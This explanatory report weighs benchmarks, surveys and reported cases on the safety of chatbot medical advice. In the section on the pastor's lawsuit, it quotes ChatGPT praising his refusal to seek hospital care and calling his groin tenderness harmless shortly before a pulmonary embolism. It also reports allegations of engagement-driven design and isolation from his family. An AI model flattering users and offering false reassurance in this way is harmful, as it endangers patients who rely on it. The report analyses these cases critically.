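Wu and colleagues warn against reading the benchmark's harm rates as rates of harm in real life. The cases are difficult enough that a doctor wanted a specialist's help, and the grading was strict, often counting an action as omitted if the answer implied it without stating it. Klaus and MacCarthy therefore go beyond what the benchmark can show when they describe the harm rates as a threat to people who seek medical advice from chatbots.

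This is the only one of the four tests that compared AI directly with doctors. The team asked 101 generalist physicians to write plans for six cases each, and graded them the same way as the AI answers. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' overall scores, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. Many left out appropriate recommendations that the AI had given them.

| Test | Who judged the answers | Blinding | Doctors on the same task |
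|---|---|---|---|
| Tiller and colleagues | Two experts for each subject | Not mentioned in the journal's release | None |
| Omar and colleagues | Probably software, given the number of queries | Less important, since the false claims were known in advance | None |
| Rao and colleagues | Medical students, one per answer, with an answer key | Not stated | None |
| Wu and colleagues | A language model, using physicians' ratings of possible actions | Physicians rated actions, not whole answers, without seeing each other's ratings | 101 physicians |

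Blinding matters most for Tiller's study, because its experts had to decide what might mislead a layperson. But all the answers came from chatbots, so blinding could have hidden only which chatbot wrote each one. If experts judge answers more harshly when they know an AI wrote them, as the MIT team believed its physicians did, only mixing in answers from doctors could have prevented that bias.

Wu and colleagues used a language model to grade other models and checked its grades against those of three physicians. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the physicians averaged 0.80, and the physicians' agreement with one another averaged 0.78.

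### The models of autumn 2026

The chatbots people use now are newer than those in any of the four tests. *TeleMedBench* (2026), released in November, tested recent models in interactive online consultations. GPT-6 Astra passed 23.4% of the consultations, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 21.1%, and Gemini 4 Argon passed 19.4%. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, passed 4.0%.

These pass rates measure how often a model met the benchmark's standard for a consultation, so they don't mean that about 80% of the models' answers were wrong. The jump from 4% to 21% between two versions of Claude Opus suggests fast progress, but many of the earlier version's consultations may have fallen just short of the pass mark.

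The models look much better when compared with doctors. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a September study of 150 primary care cases, 20.7% of physicians' plans were rated poor or very poor, compared with 4.7% for Anthropic's Opus, 6.7% for OpenAI's GPT and 14.0% for Google's Gemini. The models also scored higher on average for both the tests and the treatment they proposed. On cases like these, someone who trusted a leading model as much as a doctor would not be trusting it too much.

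OpenAI's own evaluations from earlier in the year had similar results. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) had physicians answer every task in the HealthBench Professional benchmark, with unlimited time, web access and questions matched to their specialty. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians still outscored them. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional* (2026) lists ChatGPT for Clinicians at 59, compared with 48.1 for the underlying GPT-5.4 and 46.2 for the older GPT-5. The scores are low partly because the test is hard, with physicians deliberately trying to make a model fail in about a third of the examples.

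In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users could access, above answers written by other physicians. The company also reported that the share of ChatGPT's health responses with a possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not give the starting rate, so patients can't tell how common such responses still are. The share could have fallen from 10% to 2.9%, or from 1% to 0.29%.

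Results for old models are still presented as current. In October, *Large Language Models Fail One in Four Medical Queries* (Yesil, 2026) reported that "current models" were about 76% accurate on everyday health questions. Those models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Why the figures differ so much

The same answers can have an error rate several times higher under a broader definition of error. Draelos and colleagues put 222 patients' questions to four older models, including GPT-4o, and found 5% to 13% of the answers unsafe, according to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026). *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that 21.6% to 43.2% of the answers were "problematic", a broader category.

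The choice of questions matters about as much. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, from September 2026, tested five chatbots on 30 ordinary questions about recurrent mouth ulcers. Reviewers considered 16 of the 150 answers (about 11%) potentially unsafe, and five of those problems were minor. Tiller's questions about stem cells and raw milk produced a far higher rate of problematic answers, though the chatbots were older and "problematic" was defined differently from "potentially unsafe".

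Tests also differ in how they treat omissions. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) gives examples of both an omission (leaving out emergency precautions related to miscarriage) and wrong advice (recommending that infants drink water). Omar's team looked only at false claims, while omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found. The number of omissions found depends partly on how much the experts expect an answer to cover, and a short answer can hardly include everything on a list of 42 actions. Omissions are also particularly hard for a layperson to notice, because nothing in the answer looks wrong.

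A conversation gives a chatbot more chances to make a mistake than a single question does. If each reply has probability p of being unsafe, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply among n is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5% and five replies, this is about 23%.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) is the largest study of real use. ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their chat histories from December 2022 to February 2026, which included 15,555 conversations about health. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, and the researchers scored each conversation by its worst reply. The median conversation scored 6, but about one in five scored 3 or lower, which counted as high-risk. The rate for single replies must be lower, perhaps much lower, because one high-risk reply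 was enough to make the whole conversation high-risk.

Risk was 8% to 12% in conversations about general health information, but 33% to 48% when people asked about symptoms or managing a condition. When the researchers had Gemini rate the replies again using what each person had told ChatGPT in earlier conversations, the share at high risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Advice to fast, for example, may be harmless for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder. Tests that use a single question with no history can't detect this problem.

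Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also found that the high-risk rate rose with each new model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell with GPT-5.2, but only in India and Nigeria. This rise is hard to reconcile with the steady improvement in other tests. People may have asked the newer models more serious questions or had longer conversations with them, which could have made the conversations riskier even if the models improved. The rating model may also have made mistakes, and no clinician checked the replies it rated safe.

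### The error rate for a typical question

As a rough estimate, one in ten chatbot answers to ordinary requests for health information contains something a careful reviewer would consider unsafe. The study of mouth ulcers found 11%, and Draelos and colleagues found 5% to 13%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found 8% to 12% for general information, but they counted whole conversations rather than single answers. The studies used different questions and different judges, so their agreement may be partly luck. None of them gives a rate for the leading models of autumn 2026, which is probably lower.

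Accuracy also depends on the product. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, contained inaccurate or harmful content in 13.0% to 35.4% of answers, depending on the type of question, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). The average across all types is about 22%. That figure covers only answers to questions where the scoring guide listed a specific error to look for, so the rate for all searches could be quite different. Someone who reads the search summary may get worse advice than someone who asks a leading chatbot the same question.

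The estimate of one in ten doesn't apply to symptoms that might be urgent. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a test from earlier in 2026 in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. Even if newer models have halved that rate, a person with chest pain would take a serious risk by relying on a chatbot's reassurance. A trust rating of 4 out of 5 seems about right for a leading chatbot's explanation of what a blood test measures, but too high for its advice that a sudden headache can wait until morning.

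## What surveys and reported cases show outside the laboratory

About one in four American adults has asked an AI tool about their health, usually in addition to seeing a doctor. Only about one in six or seven says they trust AI as much as a doctor, so most people don't describe themselves the way the January headlines did. But a few people have been seriously harmed after following what they took to be a chatbot's advice. Surveys can't show how many such cases there are, and in the best-known cases it is unclear exactly how the chatbot responded or how much of the harm it caused.

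### How many people ask, and what they do next

In the most detailed survey, the polling company Gallup and the health organisation West Health questioned a nationally representative sample of more than 5,500 adults from Gallup's panel between 27 October and 22 December 2025. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports that 25% had used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice. West Health (2026) estimates that this equals over 66 million people.

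Other surveys give similar or lower figures. The Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026) reports that in a Pew Research Center survey, 22% had used chatbots for health information and 36% had used social media. In another Gallup report, covered by TechTarget, 16% turned to chatbots for medical information and nearly three-quarters turned to doctors. The 16% figure may be lower because of the wording, since someone who has asked a chatbot once might not say they "turn to" it.

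Among people in the West Health-Gallup survey who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 59% had done their own research with it before seeing a doctor and 56% had done so afterwards. In the same group, 16% couldn't get access to a provider, 14% couldn't pay for a visit, and 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider in the past. Cost was a reason 32% of those in households earning less than $24,000 a year used AI, compared with 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more. Without a chatbot, people who can't afford a doctor may have to rely on a web search or go without advice.

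Fourteen percent of recent users said the AI's advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If 66 million people have ever used AI for health, there can't be more recent users than that, so the published percentages support at most about 9 million (14% of 66 million).

Nobody checked whether these people needed the visits they skipped. Some probably had a cold and were right to stay home, while others may have missed something serious. Similarly, 11% of recent users said an AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe, but this doesn't measure how often the advice was wrong, because people can only report the unsafe advice they notice and may object to sound advice that surprises them.

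### Whom people say they trust

In the West Health-Gallup survey, 33% of recent users trusted the accuracy of AI health information, 34% distrusted it, and the rest did neither. Only 4% trusted it strongly. Since 14% had skipped a visit, at least 10% did so without strongly trusting the AI. This is an example of reliance exceeding stated trust, although most of these people could still have trusted the AI somewhat.

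Researchers at the University of Southern California and Baruch College ran two nationally representative surveys and presented the results at the annual meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis. About one person in six trusted AI as much as a medical expert, according to Digital Watch's *People trust doctors more than AI*, which gives neither the sample sizes nor the exact questions. People who had used tools such as ChatGPT were more positive about AI. Using it may have reassured them, or people who already viewed AI favorably may have been more likely to try it.

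The other result comes from a commercial poll, Talker News' *Trust robots over doctors?* (2026), which reported in October that one in seven Americans trusted AI chatbots as much as a doctor. The poll questioned 1,000 millennial parents and 1,000 members of the general population, so the combined sample overrepresents young parents. Its result is close to the academic one but deserves less weight. According to the headline, many AI users "already do" trust robots over doctors, but trusting a chatbot as much as a doctor is not the same as trusting it more.

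### Comfort with AI in the clinic

Surveys about doctors' own use of AI seem to disagree, mainly because their questions cover different topics. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a Gallup survey from November 2026. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) covers results that Pew released in October. Handler, Nair and colleagues presented their results the same month in *Your doctor may already be using AI* (2026). *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (HealthDay, 2026) reports that Ohio State University's medical centre surveyed 1,007 people in January, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. In May, Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) reported on a poll of 1,000 people.

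| Survey | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions that a clinician can review and override | Over half comfortable |
| Pew | A provider relying on AI for their diagnosis and treatment | 60% uncomfortable |
| Handler and colleagues | Their doctor using AI | About one in four comfortable |
| Ohio State | AI as part of their care | 42% open to it |
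| Verasight | Who should adjust their medicines | 62.9% would trust only a human |

In the Gallup question, a clinician could overrule the AI, while "relied on" in the Pew question suggests a doctor who doesn't check its output. People may also want some control themselves. In a Pew Research Center survey conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026, 53% felt they had little or no say in whether a provider used AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say.

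The trend in patients' attitudes is also unclear. Vaidya writes that patients are becoming more comfortable with AI making clinical decisions, but in the Ohio State surveys the share of people open to AI in their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. If the two surveys were of similar size, that drop is probably too large to be due to chance.

The November survey also asked primary care clinicians whether their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 36% believed they were, 20 points below the share of patients who were comfortable. This gap is a poor measure of how far clinicians underestimate patients' comfort, because it compares the share of clinicians who hold a belief with the share of patients who feel comfortable. If just over half of patients are comfortable, a well-informed clinician could reasonably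 answer either way.

The headline of Thompson (2026), *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, suggests a comparison between patients' comfort and doctors' own. The 36% figure can't support that comparison because it is the doctors' guess about their patients.

### Why surveys favour doctors when blinded raters favour AI

People in surveys clearly favour doctors. The label experiments also found a preference for doctors as a source, but that explains only part of the survey result, because the MIT participants trusted GPT-3's accurate answers about as much as the doctors' answers even when the labels were truthful.

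One likely reason is that people who answer a survey think of their own doctor, or of a consultation, where a doctor can examine them, order a test and take responsibility for the outcome. The doctors in the MIT study were strangers on a forum. Most people in the general surveys also had little or no experience of asking an AI about their health, so they were judging it by its reputation, while the blinded raters were judging an answer they had read.

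People also seem to separate how clear an answer is from how accurate it is. In a Pew survey of people who get health information from AI, 48% found it convenient and 41% found it easy to understand, but only 18% thought it highly accurate, according to Digital Health Insights. The blinded MIT participants could judge clarity, where GPT-3 had its largest lead, but had little way of checking accuracy. A survey question about trust reminds people of their doubts about accuracy, but reading a clear, unsigned answer may not. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits both sets of results.

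### The man who replaced salt with bromide

The best-documented medical case comes from *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, August 2025). A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and doctors held him involuntarily.

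His blood test registered bromide as chloride, a component of table salt, so his chloride level looked too high. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. Bromide was once a common ingredient in sedatives, and too much of it can cause psychosis, a condition called bromism. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

Once he had improved, the man said he had read about the harms of salt and decided to remove chloride from his diet as an experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it for three months. He said he had read there that bromide could replace chloride. Eichenberger and colleagues thought this substitution was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning.

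The doctors who reported the bromide case never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, and they say they will never know for certain what it told him. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning. It also did not ask why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account believable, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT recommended eating bromide. VICE's report that ChatGPT "told him to replace table salt" goes further than the evidence.

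The man's own ideas also mattered. He already distilled his own water and ate such a restricted diet that he lacked several vitamins. ChatGPT seems to have given a dangerous fact to someone who had already decided on the experiment. A doctor would almost certainly have asked what the substitute was for.

OpenAI did not dispute the case in its comments to the press. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson referred the publication to the company's terms, which say its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The company also said its safety teams were working to reduce risks and to train its products to suggest seeking professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*.

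### The growth that was not a haemorrhoid

There is much less evidence for the second case. According to VICE, a Moroccan man asked ChatGPT about a cauliflower-like growth near his anus. The chatbot mentioned haemorrhoids and suggested elastic ligation, in which a rubber band cuts off the blood supply to a swollen vein. He tried to do this himself with a thread and arrived at hospital in agony. Doctors removed the growth, which was a genital wart three centimetres across.

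VICE's short account doesn't quote the chatbot or say that it told the man to carry out the procedure himself, so it's unclear exactly what ChatGPT advised. Elastic ligation is an ordinary treatment for haemorrhoids when a doctor does it. If ChatGPT only named the usual treatment for the wrong condition, its mistake was the diagnosis, and the man made the more dangerous decision. If it explained how to do the procedure at home, it would bear much more of the blame.

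### The pastor and the pulmonary embolism

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor living in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 21 July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) is one side's account, but it quotes many of ChatGPT's messages, so it gives far more evidence of what the chatbot said than there is in either of the other cases. Winters's lawyers chose those messages, though, and OpenAI may point to others that read differently.

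Winters started using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, in June 2024. When he asked about numbness in his thigh that October, it listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. The complaint alleges that such disclaimers became rarer as he asked for more personal advice.

On 8 June 2025, he became so dizzy during a sermon that he had to stop the service. Emergency staff examined him and told him he seemed stable. He spent most of the next five weeks in a recliner.

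In the quoted messages, ChatGPT told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control things like blood pressure. It told him he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". It mentioned seeing a neurologist and wrote that some drugs might help "with a skilled provider", but also told him he could probably recover without medication.

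Winters had a massive pulmonary embolism on 13 July. Hours earlier, he had described a tenderness in his groin to ChatGPT, which answered that it was "not something dangerous". Clots that cause pulmonary embolisms often form in the legs or pelvis before travelling to the lungs, so new groin tenderness in someone who had barely moved for weeks was a reason to seek care urgently. If the quotations are accurate and complete, ChatGPT's advice was clearly bad.

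It is harder to establish what the advice caused. According to the complaint, Winters's doctors concluded that the embolism developed because he had moved so little. But they also thought smaller embolisms might have caused his earlier symptoms. If so, some clots may have formed before he took to the recliner, and the main effect of ChatGPT's advice would have been to delay the diagnosis. Dizziness also made it difficult for him to move, regardless of ChatGPT's advice. A court would have to weigh these possibilities, along with the claims that OpenAI designed the product to keep him engaged and that ChatGPT isolated him from his family.

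In the hospital records, one doctor rejected the diagnosis of dysautonomia and described it as "self-diagnosed from the internet". Occupational therapists named ChatGPT and noted that its information was unreliable or incomplete. These notes support the claim that the patient had relied on bad information, but they aren't independent evidence of how ChatGPT influenced him.

OpenAI told the press that ChatGPT is "not a doctor" and that nobody should rely on it in place of medical care. It also said that treating chatbots as the sole explanation for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the issue. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* reports both statements and notes that the company has since retired GPT-4o and invites people to upload their health records to ChatGPT Health. Winters wants the court to pause OpenAI's health products until independent auditors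 find them safe, and to make ChatGPT refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment.

According to The Next Web, the lawsuit is reportedly the first to argue that a general-purpose chatbot should be liable for bad medical advice. Whether it was first depends on what counts as medical advice, because a family had already sued over an overdose and ChatGPT's advice about drugs, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. OpenAI called that situation heartbreaking and said the version involved was no longer available.

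In *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, an article for the MIT AgeLab, Yarza Navarro-Schär cites the MIT study and treats the Winters case as an example of overtrust. That seems fair if the complaint is accurate, but the study provides little evidence about how such trust develops, because its participants read single replies from an unknown source. Winters spoke for a year to a chatbot that remembered personal details and used the language of his faith. He had turned to it after several doctors had, in his view, dismissed his symptoms. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 21% of recent users had likewise felt dismissed or ignored.

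### Help, and why it is harder to document

Many people say that AI has helped them. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 46% of those who had used it for health information felt more confident talking to a provider, 22% said it had helped them identify a problem earlier, and 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. In *How patients feel about using AI in healthcare*, by Wolters Kluwer, which sells information products to hospitals, 26% of patients said they had sought care sooner after researching a symptom with AI. All of these figures are people's own judgements, and some of the tests they avoided may have been necessary.

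Individual accounts of chatbots helping patients are often mixed. A trainee doctor writing for Johns Hopkins Medicine described a patient whose chatbot made a dramatic recommendation about a mildly abnormal test result. The advice was wrong for that patient, but it prompted them to look at their results and ask their doctor a question. The doctor could then explain the number, and the patient was more involved in their own care.

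This kind of help rarely leads to a published report. Medical journals print cases that are unusual or that teach doctors to recognise something, and lawyers take cases where someone was badly hurt. A person who goes to hospital a day earlier because of a chatbot and recovers normally may never mention it. Many harms also go unrecorded. The man with bromism revealed his use of ChatGPT only after his psychosis had improved, and patients who die at home after delaying care can't explain why they waited.

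Three cases therefore provide almost no evidence of how often chatbots cause serious harm. If one in a million of the 66 million American users had been seriously harmed, there would be about 66 cases, and at one in 10,000 there would be 6,600. Three well-known cases are compatible with either number, because nobody knows what share of serious harms reaches a journal, a court or a newspaper.

Hospitals could get a better estimate by asking every emergency patient whether a chatbot had influenced when they came in. That would count people who came sooner as well as those who waited too long, but it would miss anyone who never came in.
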